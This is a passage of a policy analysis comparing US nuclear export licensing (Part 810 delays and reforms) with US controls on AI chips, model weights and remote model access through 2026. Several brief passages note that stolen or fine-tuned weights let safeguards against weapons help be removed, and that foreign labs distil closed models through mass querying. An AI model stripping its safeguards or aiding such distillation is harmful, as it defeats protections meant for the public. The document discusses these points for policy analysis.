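The 2017 figure follows from the Department of Energy's statement that its 2018 average was over 40 percent faster. The department also told Congress that it had cut processing times by nearly half since 2016. That seems true, but processing was very slow in 2016. Nine months is still about twice the average of the 1990s, even though the department starts counting later.

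These figures cover only approvals. In fiscal 2020 the Department of Energy closed 30 applications. The Secretary approved 15 and denied four, applicants withdrew ten, and the department returned one without action. The department says it returns some applications because a foreign government hasn't sent its assurances in time, so the average excludes some of the slowest cases.

The average time also depends on the mix of cases. It will be lower in a year with more deemed exports inside the United States, which don't need foreign assurances, even if nobody works faster. Morgan Lewis' *NNSA Issues Part 810 Report to Congress for FY 2020* (2021) raises this doubt about the improvement in 2019 and asks the department to publish more detail.

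The law requires an annual report on processing times, submitted alongside the President's budget. The latest public one appears to be the report for fiscal 2020, dated February 2021. The National Nuclear Security Administration published the report's web page, *Annual Report on Part 810 Processing* (2021), that June. If there is no later report, the public has no official average processing time for any year after fiscal 2020.

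### Where the time goes

GAO examined all 89 specific authorizations that the department granted from 2008 through 2013, and divided each review into three stages. The department missed its 30-day target for the initial review on 80 of the 89 applications, and the 30-day target for interagency review on 85. The final stage had no target and had the longest median time, 125 days.

The department's longest initial review took almost three years (1,035 days). Bowen found a similar spread, with some applications taking 200 days and others 600 or more. For a company bidding on a reactor, this uncertainty may be worse than a long but predictable wait, because the buyer's deadline for bids is usually fixed.

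The stages can be broken down further by who controls them:

| Stage | Who controls it | Evidence on time |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the application | Applicant | Not in the department's averages |
| Technical, legal and policy analysis | Energy Department | Median of 71 days for initial review, 2008–13 |
| Consultation with other agencies | NRC, Commerce and Defense, plus the Director of National Intelligence for China and Russia | Median of 105 days for the interagency stage, 2008–13 |
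| Foreign assurances | Foreign government, at State's request | More than two years in some cases |
| Concurrence | State Department | No separate figure |
| Final package and signature | Energy Department | Weeks or months for the signature, according to Bowen |

The Department of Energy has repeatedly told Congress that foreign assurances cause the most significant delays. Neither it nor the State Department can make another government respond to a request. But foreign assurances explain only part of the delay, because the initial review comes before the State Department asks for them. That review includes a laboratory's technical review, the draft recommendation, and clearance by the Energy Department's own lawyers and policy staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation* (2019). The Energy Department was responsible for the time this work took, a median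 of 71 days against a target of 30.

The Secretary used to sign authorizations "subject to the receipt of assurances", so officials could finish their work while foreign governments considered their assurances. Around 2005, the department also began taking these steps one after another, which Bowen names as one cause of the longer processing times.

In 2020 the pandemic slowed reviews by the Director of National Intelligence. The department needs those reviews before it can send the Secretary a recommendation on an application to export to China or Russia, so those applications were delayed too.

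### Repairs to the process

In 2013 the department began a review of its own procedures. Outside specialists in Six Sigma, a method companies use to find delays and errors in their operations, studied records from 1982 to 2015 and interviewed several dozen people. The department then replaced paper applications with an online system called e810, dropped duplicate internal reviews, and arranged for most reviews to run while the State Department seeks assurances. In December 2015 it also set new targets for each stage, according to GAO. In 2020 the department wrote a guide for American embassies on getting the assurances.

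These changes probably explain much of the faster approvals after 2017. They restored most of the pre-2005 arrangement but not the early signature. Bowen recommended restoring that too, so that a company would know its government had approved the transfer and was waiting only for the other government's assurances. The company still couldn't share anything until those arrived, so the US government would give up little control.

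#### A fast track

Part 810 already has one fast track, for safety advice on existing reactors. The Department of Energy has 45 days to approve the work in writing, and if it doesn't answer, the company has no authorization.

Bowen proposed two more fast tracks for countries with strong nonproliferation commitments, one for transfers that need foreign assurances and one for those that don't. Light-water reactor technology, which many suppliers sell, could qualify. If the department didn't respond within a set period, such as 45 days, the transfer would count as approved, although the company would still have to wait for any assurances. This would give the department a much stronger reason to meet its deadline, but an overworked office could approve a transfer by not getting to it. That risk is acceptable for widely available technology only if the countries and activities are chosen carefully.

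#### Delegating the signature

The Secretary personally signs even minor authorizations and amendments. Letting a lower official sign them would be the simplest way to save time, and it needn't change the review.

It isn't clear whether the law lets the Secretary delegate approvals. Congress requires the annual report to name any officer to whom the Secretary delegated one, which suggests that it does. The Secretary delegated none in fiscal 2019 or 2020. In October 2021 slides on the National Academies website, the department wrote that this authority "may not be delegated" at present. Perhaps Congress had allowed delegation and the department hadn't put it into effect, but neither document explains the difference.

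The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Export Control Reform* says the department has a fast-track procedure for cases that don't need the Secretary's approval, and asks the department to extend it to more technology with a low proliferation risk. A fast track saves less time if every approval still has to go to the Secretary.

#### Listing more countries

Once a country is on the list of generally authorized destinations, exporters no longer have to wait for a specific authorization to send it ordinary reactor technology. Thailand's listing took about as long as an average specific authorization, but the department has to list a country only once.

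This reform can't do much about the most contested cases. American companies have needed specific authorization for China and Russia since the rules began in 1956, and for India since 1983. These countries are off the list because of American policy towards them, which a faster procedure wouldn't change.

### What the 30-day order counts

President Trump's order of May 23, 2025, as published in the Federal Register, requires the Secretary to approve or deny each request for a technology authorization within 30 days. The 30 days begin only when the department has a complete application and has finished its own analysis. They exclude time spent waiting for the State Department's concurrence or for the foreign government's assurances.

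Suppose a company applies to share reactor designs with a utility in an unlisted country. The Department of Energy asks for missing details and has a complete application on day 30. It finishes its analysis on day 90 and sends it to the other agencies. Defense, Commerce and the NRC reply by day 130, but the foreign government doesn't send its assurances until day 260. The State Department concurs on day 270, and the Secretary of Energy signs on day 290.

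| Way of counting | Days |
|---|---|
| Bowen: application to approval | 290 |
| Annual reports: complete information to approval | 260 |
| The 2025 order: after the analysis, without the waits for State and the foreign government | 20 |

The company has waited more than nine months, and the department has met its deadline with ten days to spare.

The time limit covers only consultation with the other agencies and the Secretary's decision. Consultation often won't count either, because the State Department is usually considering the application at the same time. In practice, the order mostly limits how long an application can wait for a signature after the State Department has agreed. That would still be useful if the signature takes weeks or months.

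If the State Department concurs early, the order could conflict with the agencies' existing procedures from 2016. Those give reviewers 30 business days, or about six weeks, which is longer than the order's total time limit. The order doesn't direct the other agencies to respond sooner.

The order also leaves the department a lot of discretion. Officials decide when their own analysis is complete, so they can delay the start of the clock. An application isn't automatically approved when the department misses the deadline, and the order gives companies no right to sue. An official who is short of time can also meet the deadline by refusing the request.

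In 2017, Bowen asked for an executive order modeled on one for dual-use goods, which sets time limits for each agency and a way to settle disputes between them. The 2025 order has neither. It also omits another of Bowen's requests, a requirement that work continue while the United States waits for assurances.

### Results so far

Thailand's listing is the clearest result from 2026. The Department of Energy said the listing would let American companies "charge ahead in new markets". But it doesn't show whether the department now handles individual applications faster.

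There appear to be no public figures on that for 2025 or 2026. Even if the department announced that it had decided every request within 30 days, it would also need to publish the time from application to approval to show whether authorizations had become faster. That total could rise even as decisions got quicker, if officials took longer over the analysis and then signed promptly.

### Are foreign suppliers faster?

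The main argument for speed comes from industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute says the department typically takes several months to authorize even preliminary exchanges with a buyer, while other leading suppliers need five weeks to three months. It argues that this delay reduces US sales and US influence over safety and nonproliferation. The institute's *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports*, published when Bowen's study came out, also reported Representative Bill Johnson's view that longer approval times could be inhibiting trade.

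Bowen gives the periods that foreign rules allow for a decision:

| Supplier | Stated period |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 15 days |
| Russia | 25 to 45 days |
| Japan | 90 days |
| France | nine months |

These figures are legal limits from the comparison that the law firm Pillsbury wrote for the institute in 2012, and Bowen says actual times may differ. Other countries might also pause the count while officials wait for something, as the United States now does. France's limit of nine months equals the department's actual average in 2019 and 2020, so the institute's upper figure of three months doesn't fit all the main suppliers.

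The comparison also leaves out the American system's main advantage, which is that companies don't have to apply at all for generally authorized activities. Bowen thinks Part 810 is more efficient than other countries' systems for those activities. The need for assurances can't explain the gap by itself, because the other major suppliers belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and have to obtain them too. State ownership probably helps some of these suppliers, since a government that owns the reactor company can arrange the approval and the sale together.

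The institute is probably right that American companies are slower in the cases that need an application, but there is little evidence of how many sales they have lost as a result. Price, financing and diplomatic ties also matter to a reactor buyer. The delay comes at a bad time, though, because a technology authorization can hold up the bid itself. Pillsbury found that the NRC usually takes a year or more to license a first reactor export, but by then the buyer has generally chosen a supplier.

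The case for a slower review comes mainly from officials and some members of Congress. The State Department insists on the assurances. The 2015 law that added the intelligence review also required the Energy Department to consider the risk of proliferation and diversion when streamlining the process. In April 2019, after the Saudi authorizations became public, Senator Markey introduced a bill that would have required regular reports to Congress on individual approvals.

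The department's weak oversight after approval strengthens their case. Officials told GAO in 2014 that they analyzed less than 10 percent of exporters' reports in depth and had never taken formal action over a violation. GAO recommended using risk to choose which reports to study closely, but the department declined. If officials rarely examine a transfer closely once it has started, most of the control depends on the review beforehand.

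The China applications also give a good reason to let a difficult review run long. A strict 30-day limit would have forced the department to decide on many of the applications without the newer intelligence on military diversion, and the department couldn't have taken the technology back afterwards. This doesn't justify waiting weeks or months for the Secretary's signature, because by then the laboratory, the other agencies and the State Department have finished their reviews.

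## Are model weights equipment, material or technology?

Every permission described so far depends on how the export is classified, for example as a coolant pump or as the pump's design. A government has to classify model weights before it can decide who should license them or how long a review should take.

### Commodity, software and technology

The Commerce export rules sort items into commodities, software and technology. The table gives shortened definitions from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, with the nearest nuclear category beside each.

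| Commerce category | Definition | Nearest nuclear category |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity | Any article, material or supply except technology and software | Equipment and material |
| Software | One or more programs, meaning sequences of instructions that a computer can carry out | Technology, which includes computer codes |
| Technology | Information necessary to develop, produce, use, install or repair an item, in any form | Technology, which also includes assistance |

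Nuclear law sorts exports into equipment, material and technology, with no separate category for software.

Model weights don't fit any of the Commerce definitions well. They aren't a physical article. They aren't quite a program either, because they contain no instructions, only the numbers that a program multiplies. "Technology" can take any form, but it has to be information necessary for making or using some item. Weights are the part of a model that makes it work, not information about how to build or operate it.

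The definition lists "models" among the forms technology can take, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, well before anyone had this kind of model in mind.

Whether weights are classified as software or technology affects when sharing them requires a license. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the deemed-export rule covers controlled technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Weights resemble object code because people can't read them. If BIS had classified them as object code, a laboratory could have shared them with any foreign engineer in its American offices without a license.

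### The first American control on weights

BIS classified model weights as technology. The 2025 diffusion rule, since rescinded, added entry 4E091 to Commerce's control list, where the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains how to count them, using a very simple network as its example. Each weight takes two operations when the model processes a piece of data, and four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the weight. This gives:

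training operations = 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data

For a language model, a piece of data is a token, which is a word or part of one. A model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10¹² × 17 × 10¹² ≈ 10²⁶). Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest open models when BIS wrote the rule, had 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion tokens of training data. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold. At the speeds developers usually get, 30,000 H100 chips would need about three months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

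The entry exempted published weights, however large the model. It also exempted closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they were weaker than the best open model. To apply this exemption, officials would estimate how many operations a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model. If they estimated 4 × 10²⁶, the threshold for closed models would rise to that number. Later improvements in training methods would not lower it. Exporters could rely on official guidance on the current threshold or ask BIS to classify their model.

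BIS would normally refuse a license to send covered weights outside the rule's group of 18 allies. Companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country could keep weights almost anywhere except Macau and arms-embargoed countries, if they met security standards. They could also share weights with their foreign employees without a deemed-export license.

A foreign developer might still have trained a model on rented American chips and taken the weights home. BIS therefore added a warning for cloud providers to its compliance guidance. The warning applied when a provider was helping to train a model that 4E091 would cover and the customer or its parent company had its headquarters outside the allied group. The provider was then supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to apply. A provider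 that allowed an unlicensed export risked a charge of aiding it. But the training needed no permission, and the provider had to rely largely on the customer's answer.

### The drafters' reasons

BIS argued that weights are the part of an advanced model that a rival can't easily reproduce. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and others can work out much of the rest, but producing new weights takes thousands of chips and months of training. Access to the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that keep a public chatbot from helping with, for example, a biological weapon. A terrorist group that stole one copy might keep the model's full abilities indefinitely, and copies could spread anywhere in the world at once.

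The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the number of training operations a "reasonable proxy" for what a model can do. Performance tends to rise with that number, and developers set it in advance. BIS put the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because models below that level were already in data centers around the world and available from foreign developers. Government experts expected the next generation to be considerably more dangerous. BIS said it would consider better measures if they became available.

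The argument about permanence is sound, but the threshold based on training operations is weaker. Training methods keep improving, so the same number of operations produces a better model each year, and a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model released in December 2024, took only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold, yet it performed close to the leading American models of that year on many tests. Nuclear thresholds are more durable because the properties of uranium enriched to 90 percent have not changed since 1978.

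### Comparing weights with nuclear exports

Definitions don't settle much here. It is more useful to ask which of the older controls would still work on weights.

| | Reactor fuel | Reactor equipment and AI chips | Designs and skills | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does use consume it? | Yes | Slowly, through wear | No | No |
| Can an inspector count it? | Yes, by weight | Yes, by unit | Hardly | Only the copies the holder reveals |
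| Can the buyer copy it? | Not without an enrichment plant | Not without advanced factories | Files easily, skills slowly | Yes, exactly and almost for free |
| Does it work without an expert? | No | No, it needs trained operators | No, someone has to apply it | Mostly, given chips and competent engineers |
| Can the supplier get it back? | In principle | In principle | No | No, once someone has copied it |

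Weights resemble nuclear material mainly in how they are made. American consent rights cover plutonium made in an exported reactor, and the diffusion rule similarly covered weights that a foreign company produced abroad on controlled chips. The rule treated the data center as a "plant" and the chips as its "major components". American rules would still have applied to the weights if the company later fine-tuned them on other hardware.

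Once model weights exist, they no longer resemble nuclear material. A country with twice as much plutonium can make twice as many bombs, but a second copy of the same weights mostly adds another place from which they can be stolen. A quota on weights would therefore be as pointless as a quota on reactor drawings. The 10²⁶ operations figure measures the computation used to train a model, not the quantity being shipped, which is what effective kilograms measure for nuclear material.

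Weights are most like technology in how easily they spread. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill about a terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can send it in under 15 minutes. A right of return like the one in Section 123 would offer little protection, because the buyer could send the file back and keep a copy.

But weights are more like a machine than a design in how much work is left after the theft. Stolen designs leave most of it to do. Even with A. Q. Khan's centrifuge designs, Pakistan needed years to build a plant and get it running. Someone who steals weights skips training, which is the expensive part. Training a trillion-weight model takes tens of thousands of H100s, but sixteen, which fit in two ordinary servers, have enough memory to run it at one byte per weight. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips, but a small group looking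 for flaws in other people's software doesn't need to do that.

Model weights perform tasks as equipment does, but the fact that they spread like technology matters more when a government chooses a control, because safeguards and consent rights depend on being able to find the item later. BIS was therefore right to classify weights as technology, even though they fit its definition of technology badly. It also sensibly required secure storage abroad, much as the NRC asks about physical security before it licenses a fuel export.

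### Hard cases

#### Access without the file

Most customers of a closed model never receive its weights. They send requests to the developer's computers, which run the model and return answers. The diffusion rule added no restriction on this kind of access. According to Mayer Brown, BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

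Commerce took a different view on June 12, 2026. It told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that the company needed a license before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied even to foreign nationals who were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company said it couldn't block only foreign nationals at short notice, and it disabled both models for everyone late that day (Kahn, 2026).

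Mayer Brown considers it new that Commerce treated the model itself, not just its weights or source code, as the controlled item, and that it treated access as an export. The letter didn't identify any item that the models were needed to make or use, although the legal definition of technology requires one.

The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that Commerce's position is a considerable stretch. Access is a deemed export only if it "releases" technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access doesn't. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code. Commerce could answer that a user can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. But engineers can also recover source code from object code with a lot of work, and sharing object code isn't a deemed export.

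The essay also discusses the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that a single answer from a model could count as technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item, such as a centrifuge part. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and the letter restricted two whole models.

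Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The withdrawal didn't settle whether access is an export. A customer with employees in Canada had already sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would explicitly let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests its sponsors doubt that BIS can do so now.

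Treating access as a service seems the better reading. A company that sells electricity across a border hasn't exported its reactor. The supplier can also measure the service and stop it. Anthropic shut off both models within hours, which it could not have done if its customers had held the weights. The government may still have good reasons to restrict access to a model that can find and exploit software flaws, but it would do better to ask Congress for that power than to stretch the meaning of "release".

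#### A fine-tuned copy

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular purpose. Under 4E091, the operations used in fine-tuning counted toward the total, so fine-tuning a closed model could not remove it from the entry.

The rule was more lenient with open models. If a company fine-tuned one and kept the result private, 4E091 still exempted the result unless the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 percent of the operations needed to match the best open model. The second limit was higher if matching that model took more than 10²⁶ operations. If it took 4 × 10²⁶, for example, the company could use up to 10²⁶ operations of its own.

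Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of these amounts, but it can strip out a model's safeguards or add specialized data about pathogens. The entry's coverage did not depend on what the extra training was for. This is a gap, though controlling the fine-tuned copy would achieve little when anyone can download the original and repeat the work.

#### A model distilled from another's answers

In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a strong model and uses them to train another, usually smaller one. The new model picks up some of the strong model's abilities, although its developer never had the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic has frequently warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have systematically queried its models to do this.

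4E091 addressed the problem. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it.

Suppose a company spends 5 × 10²⁴ operations training a small model entirely on the answers of a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶. The small model's own training is a twentieth of the threshold, but the closed model's training also counts, which brings the total to more than 2 × 10²⁶, so the entry covers the small model. If the answers came from an open model instead, the company would add only the operations used to generate them, and the small model would probably be exempt.

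This is much like Section 123's treatment of a plant built with sensitive nuclear technology, and it has the same weakness, because someone has to trace where the knowledge came from. Text from a closed model looks like any other text, and a developer that wants to hide its source can rewrite it or mix it with other text. A Chinese laboratory could also distill an American model and use the result at home, where BIS has little enforcement power. The original model's developer is better placed to act because it can watch for suspicious patterns of questions and close the accounts. That is another reason to think of interface access as a service that needs supervision.

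#### Leaked weights

In early 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but the weights kept circulating.

It isn't clear how 4E091 would have treated such a leak, because the entry exempted "published" weights without addressing whether weights released by a thief counted as published. If they did, a leak would have freed everyone from the control on those weights, including the company that had failed to protect them. It could also have raised the threshold for every other closed model, if the stolen model became the best published one. If they didn't count, law-abiding companies would have needed a license to send each other a file that anyone else could download. Stolen plutonium doesn't raise this difficulty, since it remains scarce and worth recovering.

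#### Openly released weights

An American developer would have needed a license to send its weights to a single company in Warsaw, and BIS would normally have refused it. But because published weights were exempt, the developer could have posted the same weights online for the whole world without a license.

BIS gave practical reasons for exempting open weights. It knew of no open model above the threshold, and judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed models. Open weights also let small companies build products such as translation tools, and let independent researchers test models for dangers. BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now". It could also expect commercial developers to keep their most valuable weights private, although a company with a different business model might not.

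Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, because even a freely available model needs hardware. A license for the weights would have to come before their release.

How much a control on closed weights achieves depends on how soon open models catch up. According to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), the leading American laboratories have traditionally kept their weights private, while open models are surging in popularity in the United States and elsewhere. The best open models still trail the best closed ones, but by months rather than years. If an open model matches a closed one after six months, a license requirement on the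 closed one protects a six-month lead. The exemption in 4E091 was well designed for this, because the control would lapse once the lead was gone. A slow license review would be a poor fit. The Energy Department's reviews for reactor technology averaged nine months in 2020, which could be longer than the lead.

### Is a control on weights a control on speech?

The exemption for published weights also avoided a constitutional problem. In the 1990s the US government required licenses to export encryption software and treated posting a program on the internet as an export. Two academics sued, arguing that a program is expression and that the First Amendment limits the government's power to require a license to publish it.

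Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In May 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled for him, 2–1. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the export licensing system gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no review by a court. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government then loosened the rules in January 2000, so the decision never became binding precedent.

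Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. Commerce told him that he could export a textbook chapter with the code printed in it, but not the same code in electronic form. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it accepted that the government may regulate what code does if the regulation serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules.

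One objection to using these cases to defend the publication of weights is that a person can't learn an idea by reading a trillion numbers, as a programmer can by reading Bernstein's source code. Weights are closer to object code, whose status the Bernstein panel deliberately left undecided. But researchers do publish weights so that others can check their results and study how a model works, which is part of how scientists communicate. Vagle calls it unclear whether weights are speech.

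Even if they are, the reasoning in Junger's case would give the government considerable room to regulate them, because it is concerned with what a model can do. Courts would probably uphold a license requirement for selling a secret file to a foreign company, but a ban on publishing weights would be much harder to defend, especially if it covered models no more dangerous than those already available.

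The customer that sued over Fable makes the related argument that the model and its answers are "informational materials". American sanctions law protects such materials from presidential bans, but that protection is in a different statute from the one Commerce used. The protection would matter more if a President tried to restrict AI models through sanctions.

Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech. The Bernstein panel's complaints suggest that these would be clear criteria, a firm deadline and a prompt appeal to a court. The Energy Department's 30-day limit for technology authorizations would be a poor model for the deadline because it starts late.

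## How AI exports are controlled now, sorted by layer

Model weights no longer have their own entry on Commerce's control list. The rule of November 19, 2026 deleted that entry, 4E091, as Morrison Foerster notes, and returned US AI controls to their original focus on chips. Nearly all of these controls are in the Commerce export rules, which don't divide them into layers as nuclear law does, but sorting them by the nuclear layers still helps show what is controlled and what isn't.

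### Agreements: the Gulf deals

On May 15, 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI partnership and a planned 5-gigawatt data center campus. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus, and American companies would help operate it. According to the White House summary, the Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, prevent the diversion of American technology, and finance data centers in the United States at least as large as its own. According to press reports, the Emirates could also import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. On November 18, 2025, Saudi Arabia signed a similar partnership, which the White House called a memorandum of understanding.

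These are political commitments between governments. Congress did not vote on them, and the parties don't appear to have published the full texts. Saudi Arabia has now signed both a nuclear agreement and an AI agreement with the United States, and only the nuclear agreement had to go to Congress for review.

The chips still needed licenses. Microsoft said that in September 2025 Commerce had licensed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to the Emirates. The day after the Saudi signing, Commerce authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements. Even if each chip is rated as a weaker B200, that is 1.26 billion TPP per company, more than the diffusion rule's basic cap of 790 million for a whole country over three years.

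As of early December 2026, no statute required a deal of this kind before Commerce could license chips, and neither the published drafts of the main chip bill nor press accounts of the other bills included such a requirement. Under President Biden, Commerce licensed Microsoft's first chips for the Emirates before any partnership existed. The deals may have won real promises, but a later administration could license chips without such deals or drop the existing ones.

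### Chips: who needs a license and who reviews it

Commerce lists advanced AI chips under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule restored the license requirement for three of Commerce's country groups. D:5 covers the arms-embargoed countries, including China. D:1 and D:4 cover other countries of concern, and D:4 includes Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. Buyers in Poland, whose chip imports the diffusion rule would have capped, generally need no license now, unless the buyer or its parent is headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

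An exporter applies to BIS, which refers the application to the State, Defense and Energy Departments. A 1995 executive order gives them 30 days to respond. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair, a Commerce official, makes the decision. A department that objects can appeal to higher committees and finally to the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days. None of the three departments has a veto like the one State has over nuclear technology authorizations, and no independent agency takes part.

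BIS used to presume that it would deny licenses to export advanced chips to China. Since January 15, 2026, it has reviewed applications for some of these chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exporter must show that American customers have enough supply, and a third party in the United States must test the chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the exported chips' total computing power may not exceed half of that shipped to customers in the United States. Exporters must also describe how the buyer screens its own customers and list the remote users expected in China and several other countries.

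Like the conditions of a nuclear license, these conditions cover what happens after delivery. But companies provide the evidence, whereas the NRC relies on assurances from governments, which IAEA inspectors can partly check. Companies may also make little use of these licenses. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under license. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

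Commerce has also done little so far to undo past exports. In May 2026, it confirmed that Chinese-owned companies need a license wherever they are. But data centers can keep using chips that had arrived without a license "until further notice", according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

A company that can't buy chips can rent them in another country, and BIS long treated such rentals as outside its rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) observes that the November rule narrows this position but doesn't fully reverse it. The rule regulates the chip instead of the rental. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose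 headquarters or parent company is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Under the Commerce export rules, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 per H100 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit for the B200 is about 330 chips. The largest data centers have far more, but about 760 H100s could still train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in four or five months.

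BIS adds together the computing power of "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share work as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected providers. Those chips would be of little use for training one very large model, which needs its chips closely connected, but they could work well for running a finished model for many customers. The rule will therefore probably restrict training models more than running them.

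The license requirement still applies after a chip is first sold. If a data center in Malaysia starts serving Chinese customers above the limit two years after it opens, its owner needs a license, even if the owner had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. The rule seems not to cover a data center in Virginia with the same Chinese customers, because a chip sold and used inside the United States has not been exported.

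The closest nuclear equivalent to the remote-access rule is the US consent right over what a partner does with an American reactor. Partner governments accept that right in a cooperation agreement, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has imposed the remote-access rule on foreign data centers without asking their governments. BIS instead warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. These threats may work while everyone wants Nvidia's chips, but they give host governments little reason to help with inspections.

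### Know-how about chips and know-how about AI

Commerce controls a great deal of knowledge about making chips. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes eight new and eight revised control-list entries for high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment, and related software and technology. Commerce also controls the technology for designing and producing AI chips.

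The deemed-export rule also applies some of these controls to foreign engineers in the United States. Unlike the Energy Department, Commerce uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in Canada counts as Canadian for chip technology. BIS excluded deemed exports from the AI-chip license requirements it wrote in 2023, but older controls on chip technology still cover some of the same work.

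The control most like Part 810 restricts what Americans do. Since October 2022, US citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a license to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if they use nothing made in America. BIS narrowed the rule in 2023 to avoid what Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* calls "unintended impacts", but kept the restriction on companies' support for advanced Chinese chipmaking.

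The US has no comparable control on helping someone train an AI model. Americans may not knowingly support foreign weapons of mass destruction or certain military-intelligence users, and BIS warned in May 2025 that training a model for either could count as support. Exporters also need a license to send almost any unpublished American technology to a company on the Entity List, such as the Chinese AI developer Zhipu, which BIS added in January 2025. Otherwise, AI expertise can mostly be exported without a license.

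| What an American does | License needed? |
|---|---|
| Helps a Chinese factory produce advanced chips | Yes |
| Sends unpublished AI chip designs to China | Yes |
| Sends Zhipu an unpublished training method | Yes, because of the Entity List |
| Helps train a model known to be for Chinese military intelligence | Yes |
| Helps a Chinese company that isn't on the Entity List train a commercial chatbot | Generally no |
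| Publishes a training method | No |

Allen Ho went to prison for recruiting American experts to help with civil reactors in China. Someone who recruited American engineers to improve a Chinese company's chatbot usually wouldn't break any export rule, though the engineers might break their employment contracts or trade secret law.

Like Part 810, the Commerce export rules exempt published and fundamental research, but the exemption leaves more uncontrolled in AI than in nuclear technology. Unlike a physicist who coaches a foreign reactor builder on a published paper, an AI researcher who explains a published method to a Chinese laboratory generally needs no permission. AI researchers publish so much that they can give a lot of useful advice this way.

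### What the defense bill would add

Congress may soon write some of the chip rules into law. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding a set of chip measures to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal says the measures comprise three bills and that Scott's was the last approval they needed. Congressional leaders had not released the final text by December 4, so the details could still change.

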